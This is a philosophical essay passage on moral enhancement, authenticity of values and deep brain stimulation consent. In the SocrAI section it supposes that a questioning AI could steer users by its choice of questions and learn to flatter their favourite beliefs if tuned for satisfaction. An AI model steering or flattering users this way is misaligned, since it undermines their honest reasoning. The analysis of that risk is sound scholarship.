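*Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) reports a survey that asked Americans about two ways of making a 13-year-old bully more empathetic. Some read that he would take a pill based on oxytocin, and others that he would play a video game, in either case every day for four weeks. The descriptions presented both as equally safe and effective. In half of the stories the bully was the respondent's child, and in the other half the victim was. The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 384 who finished the survey, 91 failed a comprehension check, which left 293.

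Respondents rated each proposal from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the game 42 points higher than the pill when asked about the bully taking part, and 45 points higher when asked about requiring him to, both very large effects (*d* = 1.38 and 1.39). The gap was 27 points for compulsory treatment of children at risk of becoming bullies and 43 points for compulsory treatment of all children. Respondents were also more willing to play the game themselves than to take the pill, by 39 points. It made little difference whose child the bully was, except that support for a compulsory pill was about 13 points higher when he was someone else's.

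The respondents' explanations are more useful than their ratings. Of the 202 comments against the programmes, 68 said that drugs should not be used for this, and 36 called the programme superficial because it did not deal with the causes of bullying or would not last. Both complaints were significantly more common about the pill. The second resembles the argument from bypassing, since some respondents seem to have wanted the boy to learn why bullying is wrong.

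But people also worried more about the pill's safety, although they were told it was as safe as the game. If they doubted this, part of the gap reflects fear of side effects rather than a moral view about means. The experiment also involved a child, whose parents or school would decide for him, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge an adult who chose the pill for herself. And even if everyone disliked pills, Greely could argue that they were mistaken.

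### A machine that asks questions

Lara proposes an indirect alternative, an AI system called SocrAI that would question its users as Socrates questioned Athenians. The idea develops an earlier proposal by Lara and Jan Deckers. Users would bring a moral problem and suggest an answer. SocrAI would ask whether their facts were right, their concepts clear and their arguments valid, and tell them what the main ethical theories imply about the issue. It would also monitor whether they were too tired or hungry to think well, and might use virtual reality to show them the situation from another person's position.

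Other philosophers have suggested AI advisers that recommend actions based on a list of the user's values. Lara objects that users would accept or reject the advice without learning to reason any better. *Rage against the authority machines* (2024), which also discusses artificial moral advisers, adopts a definition on which conforming to advice cannot by itself make someone a better moral agent.

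SocrAI would avoid much of what Lara dislikes about drugs. The user would supply the answers herself and could dispute any objection. She could give up one belief and keep the rest, or end the conversation before fully changing her mind. In 2021 Lara worried that machines were too slow and clumsy at dialogue to match a human teacher, but chatbots now converse fluently.

Conversation has limits that a drug might not have. Lara admits that only people who already see some value in examining their lives would put up with so much questioning. Conversation might also change a user's opinions without changing her conduct. The lawyer could conclude after a month that she ought to be kinder and still snap at a trainee the next morning. Lara hopes that convincing arguments will move people to act, especially if they worked them out themselves.

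SocrAI is also supposed to be neutral about values. Lara would give it no human or animal form and would not let it imitate users' emotions, so that they did not become attached to it. Users could interrupt at any time to ask where its information came from. These precautions would help, but Schaefer concedes that even an indirect enhancer cannot be completely neutral, because deciding which ways of thinking lead to better morals requires a substantive judgement. Lara, for example, expects moral values to be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that considers everyone's interests equally. A user who believes that she owes far more to her family than to strangers would start at a disadvantage.

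The machine also has a less visible influence through its choice of questions. Suppose the lawyer asks SocrAI whether she should give up the partnership. It could ask what her trainees will remember about her, which friends she has lost touch with, and whether she would want her daughter to live this way if she had one. Or it could ask which clients depend on her drive, what her family would have to do without, and whether she would regret wasting ten years' work. All six are fair questions, and she could answer each honestly, for reasons she can assess. But the first three would probably weaken her ambition, and the last three her wish to change.

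Lara expects SocrAI to learn from experience how to question people better, and considers this safe because it would aim only at better arguments. But someone would have to tell it what counts as better. If its makers measured success by how satisfied users felt, it could learn not to question their favourite beliefs. Lara also expects people to trust a machine more readily than a human teacher, which would make them less likely to wonder why it never raised a particular point. The lawyer could read the whole conversation afterwards, find no unfair questions, and still not know what it had left out, so she might do better to have a friend argue the other side.

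## Authenticity and whether the new values are one's own

A friend who argued the other side could help the lawyer decide, but might not be able to tell her whether her new values were really her own. Philosophers call a value authentic if it is the person's own, and they disagree about what makes it so. The answer affects how much weight her later decisions deserve. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a broad conception of autonomy on which a truly autonomous decision must connect with the person's authentic values. On that conception, if the values the lawyer gained from the compassion pill are not her own, her monthly consent to another prescription is not fully autonomous, even though she still has legal capacity.

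It helps to compare her with two other people. One is a second lawyer, just like her, whose colleague, tired of her temper, secretly crushes the same pill into her coffee every morning. The other is the first lawyer's brother, a salesman with no interest in religion, who goes to a church service after a friend's funeral and comes out a believer. Within a month he has given away most of his savings.

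### Fit with a core self

On one account, each person has a deep and fairly stable character that she discovers rather than chooses, and a value is her own if it fits that character. This matches the way people talk about finding themselves. Some patients who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder thought it had helped them become "more themselves", according to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, though others found the changes in their behaviour alien.

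Whether the lawyer's new compassion is authentic then depends on her underlying character. The pill restores her if she was a gentle child whom ten years of litigation hardened, but it hides who she is if she has always been driven. The same test applies to the woman whose coffee was drugged, because who put the pill in the cup makes no difference to whether her new values fit her character. The brother's faith is his own if he was religious all along without knowing it.

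Nobody has a good way to identify a person's core self. If a woman was gentle at six and ruthless at thirty, we need a rule for deciding which trait belongs to that core. If we favour the trait that lasted longest, a lifelong coward's first brave act is not really his. If we favour the better trait, we are judging what is good rather than describing her.

Douglas grants that moral enhancement could change characteristics central to how someone sees himself, but he thinks we plausibly have reason to preserve such characteristics only if they have some positive value. On this view, a deeply cruel man has no reason to stay cruel just because cruelty is part of his identity.

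### Self-creation

Existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre denied that people have a core to discover. On their view, people make themselves through their choices, and a value is a person's own if she has chosen to live by it and takes responsibility for doing so. DeGrazia has defended healthy people's use of antidepressants on similar grounds, as a possible means of self-creation.

The lawyer who takes the pill willingly is creating herself in this sense. The woman whose coffee was drugged made no choice, so her compassion is not her own, though it could become so if she learned about the pill and decided to keep taking it. Although the brother did not choose to be so moved in church, he chose to give away his savings, and he makes the faith his own by living according to it.

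The difficulty is that people need values in order to choose. To decide between kindness and ambition, the lawyer must already care about something, and she cannot have created everything she cares about by choosing it, because nothing would have guided her first choice. Her decision is either arbitrary or guided by values she did not create, and in the second case some of her values are her own for a reason other than choice.

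### Endorsement by second-order desires

Frankfurt thought that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, regardless of how she came to have it. Identifying with a desire means, roughly, wanting it to be the desire that moves her to act. He contrasted this with an addict who craves a drug but wishes that the craving would not move him to act. The addict does not identify with the craving, so in Frankfurt's sense it is external to him. In later work Frankfurt added that the person must be satisfied with her identification, meaning that she has no active wish to change it.

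The philosopher Gerald Dworkin also equated authenticity with identification, but he thought autonomy required procedural independence as well. A person lacks this independence if someone has manipulated or deceived her into identifying with a desire.

When the lawyer consents, her second-order desires conflict, but a year later they no longer do. She wants compassion to move her, so on Frankfurt's account it is her own. The woman whose coffee was drugged may feel exactly the same way. If she does, her compassion is just as authentic on this account, though Dworkin would deny that she is autonomous. The brother's faith also counts as his own, because he has no doubts about it.

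The obvious objection is that the pill may have produced the person's endorsement of her compassion as well as the compassion itself. A skilled brainwasher could give his victim both a desire to obey him and a second-order desire to have that desire. She would then pass Frankfurt's test because the brainwashing was so thorough. Requiring a third-order desire would not help, because the brainwasher could install that too.

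Alfred Mele makes the point with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but leads a more relaxed life. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he has her secretly brainwashed overnight to make her values match Ann's. The next day Beth endorses her new devotion to work as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers, but Beth's devotion seems to be the dean's doing rather than hers.

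A defender of endorsement could count only the second-order desires a person had before the change. This would give the right answer about Beth. But a week before the funeral, the brother would have been appalled by the idea of giving his money to a church, and it seems too strict to say that a value someone once disapproved of can never become his own.

### The right kind of history

Mele and John Christman conclude that it matters how a person acquired a value. Christman proposed in 1991 that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. He also required that nothing had interfered with her ability to reflect on herself, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mele proposes that, roughly, a person does not hold a value authentically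 if somebody instilled it by bypassing her capacities for controlling her mental life, she did not arrange the bypassing, and she cannot shed the value.

The lawyer passes both tests. The pill bypasses her reasoning, but she arranged this herself and can stop whenever she likes. The woman with the drugged coffee fails both, because she would have poured the coffee away had she known about the pill, and she cannot choose to stop taking it while she doesn't know. The brother's case depends on what happened at the church. If a sermon moved him and he was free to go home and think it over, his faith is his own. If the organisers kept him awake for three nights and away from his sister, it probably is not.

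Judging authenticity by a value's history also raises a problem, because every value has causes that the person did not choose. Perhaps the lawyer is ambitious because her father praised her only when she won prizes. She had no say in this, and at five she had little capacity for reflection that he could have bypassed. If unchosen causes make a value inauthentic, then her ambition is no more her own than the compassion the other woman got from her coffee, and nobody has any authentic values.

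Christman and Mele do not require people to have chosen the causes of their values. Christman can ask whether the lawyer would now object to how her father treated her. But her upbringing also shaped the standards by which she judges it, and someone raised in a strict sect may be grateful for that upbringing. The historical account therefore has the same problem as endorsement, only earlier in life. It can also seem too harsh, since by Mele's test, Austin-Eames's father, who was manipulated into loving his children, might not love them authentically, no matter how many years he had looked after them.

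| Account | Compassion pill taken willingly | Compassion pill given secretly | The brother's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core self | Her own only if she was compassionate underneath | Same test, same answer | His own only if faith fits his underlying character |
| Self-creation | Her own | Not her own unless she finds out and chooses to continue | His own once he commits himself to it |
| Endorsement | Her own if she identifies with it afterwards | Her own on the same condition, though for Dworkin she is not autonomous | His own |
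| History | Her own | Not her own | His own unless someone manipulated him |

Most people would probably be surest about the drugged coffee case, but only the self-creation and history accounts clearly give the answer they would expect, because both depend on more than the woman's state of mind after the change. The accounts agree more about the willing lawyer. Everyone can accept that her new compassion is her own, except someone who believes in a core self and thinks hers is ruthless.

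### Coherence with what the person values

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, draw on both the core-self and self-creation accounts. Their account is based on values and is diachronic, meaning that it considers the person over time. They also borrow from Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who holds that the attitudes most truly a person's own are those that cohere with one another. Such attitudes support each other, so they tend to last, and the person can defend them when challenged.

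On this approach, a trait is authentic if it coheres with what the person values. Pugh and colleagues distinguish the authenticity of someone's traits from the authenticity of her values, and the compassion pill affects both. The lawyer dislikes her coldness, so a drug that only made her warmer would bring her character closer to her values. But the compassion pill also changes her values, so we have to ask whether the new ones fit with those that remain. Her compassion fits fairly well, because she already wanted to be kinder, and so it may be authentic. The authenticity of her loss of ambition is more doubtful, because she was proud of her drive and had organised ten years of her life around it.

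Gradual change is easy to accommodate. If the lawyer softened over fifteen years, most of her values would stay the same in any one year and could count for or against each change. She might end up with hardly any of her original values, but each new one would have been her own when she acquired it. Sudden change is more suspect because it can leave too few of the old values to support the new ones. But speed is not decisive. If the brother had felt for years that money was not enough, and had admired his dead friend's generosity, his conversion would cohere with much of his earlier life even though it took one evening.

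Specker and colleagues cite writers on psychiatric drugs and brain stimulation who accept mild or moderate changes in a person's central characteristics but think that drastic ones usually call for stopping the treatment. The deciding factor is whether the person can fit the change into the story of her life.

The diachronic element protects the account from a counterexample. Beth's new values cohere perfectly with each other, since the dean copied the whole set from Ann. They would be authentic if coherence at a single moment were enough, but they don't cohere with what Beth valued the day before, as the account also requires. For the same reason, Pugh and colleagues reject a rival account by Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, which is synchronic, meaning it considers the person at one time.

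But a patient manipulator could satisfy this requirement. Suppose the dean had spent five years on Beth, changing one attitude every few months and waiting for the others to adjust. Each change would cohere with most of what she valued at the time, yet she would still end up as a copy of Ann. The account would need a rule about manipulation like Mele's to exclude this case.

Coherence can also develop around an illness. Pugh and colleagues apply their account to anorexia nervosa, in which a patient may value thinness above nearly everything else. After ten years, she may have arranged her friendships, her job and her idea of self-discipline around that value. It would be odd if the illness became more truly part of her the longer it went without effective treatment.

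### How people judge changes in others and themselves

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies in which young, healthy people were much less willing to take a drug for a trait they considered fundamental to identity, such as social comfort, than for one they considered less so, such as concentration. The reason they gave most often was a concern about authenticity. Of the 19 traits participants ranked, which are listed in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes and rote memory came out as the least fundamental, and empathy and kindness as the most. The compassion pill is therefore the kind of drug these people would have been most reluctant to take.

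People's reluctance to take drugs that change fundamental traits depended partly on wording. When an advertisement presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested, and they no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental traits. This makes it doubtful that they had a settled objection to changing their fundamental traits.

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five online studies, each with 79 to 318 Americans, on which mental changes make someone seem like a different person. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait and affected nothing else. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% for "the same person as before" to 100% for "completely different now". The average was 60.7% for moral traits, 51.8% for other personality traits and 39.2% for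 memories. Ceasing to be a jerk scored almost the same (64.0%) as losing empathy (64.3%), while forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20.4%.

Another of their studies included both traits that the compassion pill affects. Strohminger and Nichols asked 118 people to imagine that someone had been reincarnated with their true self intact, and to say which trait in each of ten pairs was more likely to have survived. Each pair contained one moral trait and one non-moral trait. Participants chose compassion in 78.0% of the pairs that included it and ambition in only 33.1%. They would presumably think the lawyer was gaining something central to a person and losing something more superficial. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the research, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and lists it as successful.

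These ratings may measure something other than identity. In one study, 148 people read about Jim, who loses some mental ability after a partial brain transplant. They rated whether he was still Jim on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and 7 meant complete disagreement. The average was 3.7 if he lost his memories and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience, which is still closer to neutral than to complete disagreement. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports a criticism by Starmans and Bloom that such research confuses identity with similarity. People who say that a friend is a different person since her divorce mean that she has changed a lot, and they still expect her to repay the money they lent her.

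Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) came closer to the question of authenticity by asking people whether a change in someone's behaviour reflected his true self. Participants were more likely to say it did if they thought the change was morally good. The original experiments were fairly small, with 130 and 201 participants. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both with 803 Americans after registering their plan.

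Each participant read about four people who had changed for the better and four who had changed for the worse, among them a parent, a police officer and someone with a drinking problem. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four improvements to the person's true self, compared with 2.14 of the four deteriorations. They also rated how far the changed person was being true to themselves on a nine-point scale, averaging 6.81 for improvements and 5.23 for deteriorations. Both effects were smaller than in the original experiment but still substantial. Participants attributed more than half of the deteriorations to the true self, so they didn't think that bad changes were foreign to people.

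In the second experiment, Lee and Feldman described changes that liberals tend to approve of, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and changes that conservatives tend to approve of, such as an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated how far each change came from something that had always been deep within the person. Liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives gave them 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. This effect was much larger than in 2014. Both groups had read the same descriptions, so the brother's conversion might well look more like self-discovery to a conservative neighbour than to a liberal one.

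Studies have found that people think moral change alters who someone is, but also that moral improvement reveals who they were all along. These findings seem to conflict, but a study by Kevin Tobia reduces the conflict. He found, as Heiphetz (2018) reports, that people think a change for the worse alters someone's identity more than a change for the better. People may assume that everyone is good underneath, and so think that someone who becomes kinder is showing their true self, while someone who becomes crueller is losing it.

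Surveys can show what people believe about the true self, but not whether anyone has one or whether it is good. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* (2017) quotes Strohminger's conclusion that what counts as part of the true self "is subjective" and depends on what each person prizes most. Someone who believes in a core self could reply that people are often biased about real things, as parents are about their children's talents. But he would then need a way to identify the core self without relying on these judgements, and he does not seem to have one.

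The experiments give us a reason to distrust our own reactions to cases like the lawyer's. If her new compassion seems obviously her own, we should ask whether we would say the same of her colleague's new ruthlessness, since he took the opposite pill just as willingly. The two cases are alike on both the self-creation and historical accounts. Anyone who thinks the first pill revealed the lawyer's true self and the second distorted her colleague's may only be expressing approval of compassion.

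They also matter for what her doctor should say. He has no evidence about what she is like underneath, so he has no basis for telling her that the pill would bring out the kind person she already is. He might be tempted to say it anyway, and the advertising result suggests that this could make her more willing to take the pill.

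## Deep brain stimulation and the choice between two states of one patient

The compassion pill takes up to a month to wear off, so the lawyer's doctor cannot compare her views with and without it on the same day. Doctors can come close to this with deep brain stimulation, because most of its effects fade within hours of switching off the device. Some patients feel and judge differently when the device is on than when it is off, and at least one has had to choose which state to live in.

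### How the implant works

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. The generator sends a current through the electrodes, and a remote control switches it on and off and adjusts its settings. American regulators approved the treatment for essential tremor in 1997, Parkinson's disease in 2002 and dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, in 2003 (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, 2025). Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the only psychiatric condition for which they have approved it. Researchers are also testing it for depression, anorexia and addiction.

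Nobody knows exactly why deep brain stimulation works. One hypothesis is that the current silences the neurons around the electrode, as surgically destroying them would, but only while it is on. A newer hypothesis is that the current disrupts abnormal rhythms across whole brain circuits.

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease can affect mood because surgeons usually target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in which one part helps control movement and neighbouring parts belong to circuits for thought and emotion. A current meant for the first part can reach the others, and may then change a patient's mood, her tolerance of risk, how fast she takes in information or how many considerations she can weigh at once. Doctors can often reduce these effects by stimulating through a different contact on the electrode, or by changing the strength and timing of the pulses.

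When the current stops, most of the effects stop too. Meier and D'Sa explain that the effects may take up to a few hours to wear off, whereas some psychiatric drugs have half-lives of several weeks. But switching off the device doesn't restore the brain the patient had before surgery. The electrodes leave scar tissue, and long-term stimulation may slowly alter the connections between neurons. Meier and D'Sa think that effects that are reversible at first could conceivably become permanent after some unknown length of time.

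The operation itself may also change people. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease*, a case report with a literature review, describes a study by Burdick and colleagues that included 251 Parkinson's patients. They were significantly angrier one to three months after stimulation began, and their anger scores did not change when the device was off. Scores also rose with the number of times the surgeon had passed an electrode through the brain. This suggests that the surgery caused the anger, in which case adjusting the device or switching it off would not undo it.

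### A man who chose the psychiatric ward

Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case of a choice between the two states in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease was manic because of the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost his decision-making capacity. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden.

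The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed and bedridden, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move reasonably well. No setting between the two was useful to him, and Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) report in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the margin between them had narrowed as his disease progressed. His doctors judged that he had capacity when he was not stimulated, so they relied on the decision he made in that state. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed in accordance with his wishes.

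His decision seems valid by the ordinary conditions for informed consent. He had capacity when he made it, and he had already lived in both states, whereas most patients have not experienced the outcomes they choose between. Both options were grim because of his illness, and nobody was threatening him. The choice can also be rational. A man who hates lying in bed above all else may accept mania in order to move, especially on a ward where he is less likely to ruin himself financially.

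Withdrawing consent is much harder for him than for the lawyer. She still has capacity after taking the pill, so her changed self can decide whether to continue. He loses capacity under stimulation, so nothing he says on the ward can count as a capable decision to continue or stop. Only his unstimulated self has the authority to decide, and he can exercise it only if somebody turns the current down. His doctors could do this every few months and ask again, but each time they would return him to the condition he had chosen to escape. In between, they would be relying on his earlier decision, much like a contract that binds someone's later self.

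If consent is meant to protect autonomy, the case is awkward, because the patient used his autonomy to give most of it up. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, in *I Am Who I Am* (2011), mostly denies that stimulation threatens a patient's identity, but she makes an exception for someone who can no longer "meaningfully contribute to the authorship of her own life". He shaped his life by choosing the ward, but could do little to shape it after that. Someone who thinks consent should preserve a person's ability to keep making decisions will regret his choice. Even so, his doctors could not have overruled it without treating him as incapable of making the decision, when he was capable.

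Philosophers disagree about whether the case is mainly about autonomy. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, contrasts Felicitas Kraemer, who thinks the man's decision had more to do with authenticity, with Walter Glannon, who discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter considers such readings rather speculative and notes that Kraemer's rests on the testimony of one patient. The man seems to have accepted the mania because he wanted to move, not because he wanted to be manic. On an account based on endorsement, the mania could therefore be alien to him even though the decision to accept it was entirely his own.

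### How often stimulation changes people

Estimates of how often cognitive and psychiatric problems follow deep brain stimulation vary widely. Temel and colleagues reviewed 82 published reports on 1,398 Parkinson's patients. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease* reports that they found impaired cognition in 41% of patients, depression in 8%, hypomania (a milder form of mania) in 4%, and personality change in fewer than 0.5%.

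In *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2014) got a very different answer by asking people directly. They interviewed 27 Parkinson's patients before surgery and a year later. Six of the 27 patients, and 10 of 23 caregivers, said that the patient's personality had changed. Patients with hypomanic tendencies before surgery were more likely to report a change. Of 21 patients, 12 thought their mood had improved. Standard psychiatric scales missed the changes that patients described, which may be partly why the rate in the older review was so low.

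Caregivers noticed change more often than patients did, and Sremic and colleagues say that this is common with impulsiveness and altered self-esteem. A wife may see changes that her husband cannot, but she may also be reacting to a marriage in which he suddenly needs less help. The study's 27 patients are too few to give a reliable rate for patients in general. Comparing the same people a year apart also cannot show how much of the change the stimulation caused, because Parkinson's disease gets worse in that time and patients often reduce their medication after surgery.

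*Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease* describes a 66-year-old, Mr. R, whose case shows how easily one can blame the device for too much. A few months after his stimulator was first programmed, he became so agitated on the way to the clinic that he crushed his glasses and cut his face. His doctors moved the stimulation to a higher contact on one electrode, and two days later he said that the anger had gone. About a year after that, he became irritable and paranoid, tried to get his gun to defend the house against imaginary burglars, and swung his cane at his daughter while she was driving along a cliff. His family could reasonably have suspected the stimulator again, although nobody had recently changed its settings and he began to improve before anyone adjusted them. A psychiatrist learned that he had been forced out of his job, was suing his employer, quarrelled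 constantly with his wife and had been drinking heavily on the day of the drive. His doctors attributed the second episode to these problems and to his thinking having declined somewhat.

In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists were writing more and more about changes to personality and identity, although very few studies had collected first-hand evidence of them. They called this a speculative bubble. A few vivid remarks had been very influential, such as those of patients in a 2006 study who said they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll". Gilbert and colleagues did not dismiss the changes as unimportant, and they wanted researchers to study them properly. The evidence has improved only a little since then. Sremic and colleagues still found a lack of data on psychological outcomes in 2025, and Richter warned in 2026 that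 researchers depend heavily on the testimony of patients, who may not mean the same thing as the interviewer by a word such as "autonomy".

Patients who notice a change judge it very differently from one another. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* reports that one spoke of "a second birth" and another said "I no longer feel like myself". It adds that in many cases nobody notices a change in the patient's personality. Leentjens and colleagues point out that divorce and widowhood also force people to revise their sense of who they are. They think the important question is whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating.

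De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues argue in *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) that this question has no simple answer, based partly on interviews with 18 patients who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient may dislike a change and still feel that it shows who she really is. For example, she might be sorry that she now argues with her husband but think that her old meekness came from her compulsions. De Haan and colleagues also warn that stimulation can make a patient's verdict unreliable. If it causes mania, for instance, a patient with delusions of grandeur may be delighted with his new personality.

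They also object to the suggestion that patients should deal with such changes by working them into their life stories. Sometimes the stimulation settings need to change instead. In Mr. R's first episode, for example, switching to a different electrode contact helped him more than any story about his anger would have.

Very little of this evidence concerns values directly. Lewis and colleagues asked about personality and mood, and a patient can become livelier or angrier without caring about different things. But the evidence does show that stimulation can affect a patient's mood while she applies her values to a decision, and a change in mood alone can change what she decides.

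### Asking the patient twice

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to make use of the fact that stimulation can be switched off. They distinguish threshold effects, which move a patient above or below the threshold for decision-making capacity, from supra-threshold effects, which change what she chooses while she has capacity with stimulation both on and off.

The man on the psychiatric ward shows a threshold effect in which stimulation removes capacity, but stimulation can also restore it. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, a 52-year-old whose stimulator controls her epilepsy. When it is off, her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors have to make sure it is working before they ask her to decide anything complicated. Meier and D'Sa argue that if a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, doctors should turn the device off if it was on, or on if it was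 off, at least once. They base this on the legal duty to take all practicable steps to help a person decide for herself.

If the patient has capacity, her doctors would offer to switch the stimulator to its other state, on or off, wait for the effect to take hold or wear off, and ask for her decision again. If her answer stays the same, they need to do nothing more. If it changes, she has an on/off discrepancy, meaning her choice depends on whether the stimulator is running. She could decline the test and keep her right to decide. Meier and D'Sa also think she should be told that the device might influence later medical decisions, both when she consents to the implant and when she faces such a decision.

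The same procedure could work with short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate, a common treatment for attention deficit disorder. It would be impractical for magnetic stimulation or electroconvulsive therapy because their effects last too long after a session.

### Five ways to settle Ruth's treatment

Ruth, the Parkinson's patient whose stimulator lowers her mood, has bowel cancer and can choose between two operations. The simpler one would give her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, and make her more comfortable, but leave the cancer in place. The harder one would try to remove the cancer and any affected lymph nodes, and perhaps rejoin the bowel. At her first consultation, with the device on, she finds the harder operation's risks and long recovery unacceptable, so she would presumably choose the stoma. At her second, with the device off, she feels more confident about the harder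 operation. She has capacity both times. Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed.

Her surgeons could follow the decision she makes in her usual state. If she normally keeps the device on to control her Parkinson's disease, she gets the stoma. The argument for this is that she will also recover with the device on, so she is more likely to accept the result if she chose it in that state. But if a neurologist later reduced the stimulation, her confidence could return when it was too late to remove the cancer. Mr. R's first episode suggests checking whether a different contact or setting would relieve her low mood before anyone treats it as her normal condition.

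They could instead follow her latest decision, which favours the harder operation. This gives her the most time to think and learn about her options, and it resembles what hospitals already do. But her treatment would then depend on the order of two appointments. If she had come to the first with the device off and the second with it on, she would get the stoma.

Following her earliest decision also leads to the stoma, but there is less reason to do so. Ruth would have had the least time to reflect, and her neurologist might have been testing new settings on the day of her first appointment. The law would also have to change, because a capable patient's earlier decision cannot bind her now. For the same reason, her surgeons could not hold her to what she said in her usual state if she later said something else. They could, however, schedule the last consultation for when the device is on,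 which would give whoever arranged the appointments a lot of influence over her treatment.

A fourth approach is to let Ruth respond in each state to what she said in the other. Suppose that with the device on she says, "I couldn't face months of recovery, and it might not work anyway." Her surgeons write this down word for word, switch the device off, wait, and ask again. Now she says she has got through worse and wants the chance of a longer life. Once she has replied, they read her the first answer and ask if it changes her mind. To be fair to both answers, they should then switch the device back on and read her the hopeful one. She might decide that her real worry was the months of recovery, or that she had been too gloomy about the odds. Meier and D'Sa expect this method to give the most detailed picture of what she wants, but it would take a great deal of the surgeons' time. She may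 also still give different answers in the two states after hearing both.

Finally, the surgeons could redesign the treatment until she makes the same choice in both states. If she is afraid of the recovery, they might offer more help at home or, if the cancer allows it, a stoma now and the larger operation later. A plan she accepts with the device both on and off would be the best result. But the surgeons can offer only what is medically possible, and they could also reach agreement by removing every option except one, which would leave her without a choice.

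Meier and D'Sa do not say which approach is best, because they think that depends partly on a theory of authenticity. For Ruth, it seems sensible to adjust the stimulator first, then look for a plan she would accept in either state, and, if there is none, read her own reasons back to her. If she still answers differently in each state, her last answer will legally settle the matter, and her surgeons should at least tell her this before she gives it.

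### Why no state is neutral

Ruth is not necessarily more herself when the device is off. Switching it off removes an outside influence, but her Parkinson's disease is then untreated, and scarring and any lasting changes from years of stimulation remain. Treating the off state as the true self is even harder to justify for the other patients. Margaret can decide well only with her device on. A man who has lived with a stimulator for ten years may also regard it as part of himself, and Meier and D'Sa accept that an authentic preference may sometimes be one a patient expresses under its influence.

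Ruth cannot settle the matter by introspection. Patients often cannot separate the effects of stimulation from their own reasoning, because both shape what seems to be a coherent account of why they made a choice. She will usually remember what she said in the other state, but her present mood will affect how she judges it. She might see her earlier fear as cowardice when the device is off, and her earlier hope as naivety when it is on.

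An outsider could compare both of Ruth's answers with the story of her life. A surgeon who has met her twice does not know it well enough. Her daughter might, but Ruth would have to agree to involve her, and the daughter may badly want her mother to live longer.

The lack of a neutral state matters less for questions of fact. If Ruth, with the device on, thinks she has a one-in-two chance of dying in the operation, and the true figure is one in fifty, her surgeons can correct her without deciding which mood is the right one. They can correct undue optimism in the same way. They cannot correct how much a hard recovery matters to her compared with a longer life. Her gloomier answer may be better informed in one respect, because she will probably go through the recovery with the device on, and she knows how hardship feels in that state.

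### Patients whose mood is the illness

Asking the patient both with the device on and with it off works less well for psychiatric patients. Ruth's low mood is a side effect, so her doctors can suspect that it is interfering with her decision. Pugh notes in *Clarifying the normative significance of apparent personality changes following deep brain stimulation* that in psychiatry, doctors may use stimulation precisely to change a patient's emotions and dispositions. A depressed patient who becomes more hopeful with the device on is responding to treatment as intended. If she chooses differently in the two states, the difference may show only that the treatment works.

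Switching off her device could also harm her. Meier and D'Sa warn that it may return a psychiatric patient to extreme distress, or to being a danger to herself or others. Ruth risks some hours of stiffness and tremor by answering the question with her device off, but a patient who was suicidal before treatment could become suicidal again.

Her answer in that state would still carry some weight. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, cite research in which only 5.4% of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding and 7.6% impaired reasoning when they consented to treatment. They also oppose making authenticity a test of capacity, because doctors could then dismiss any choice they disliked as not really the patient's own. But they describe a 49-year-old woman whose doctors told her that electroconvulsive therapy carried a one-in-3,000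 risk of death, and who agreed to it because she hoped to be the one who died. They consider such a patient incompetent to consent, though MacDonald's ruling on C shows that a wish to die does not by itself remove capacity in English law.

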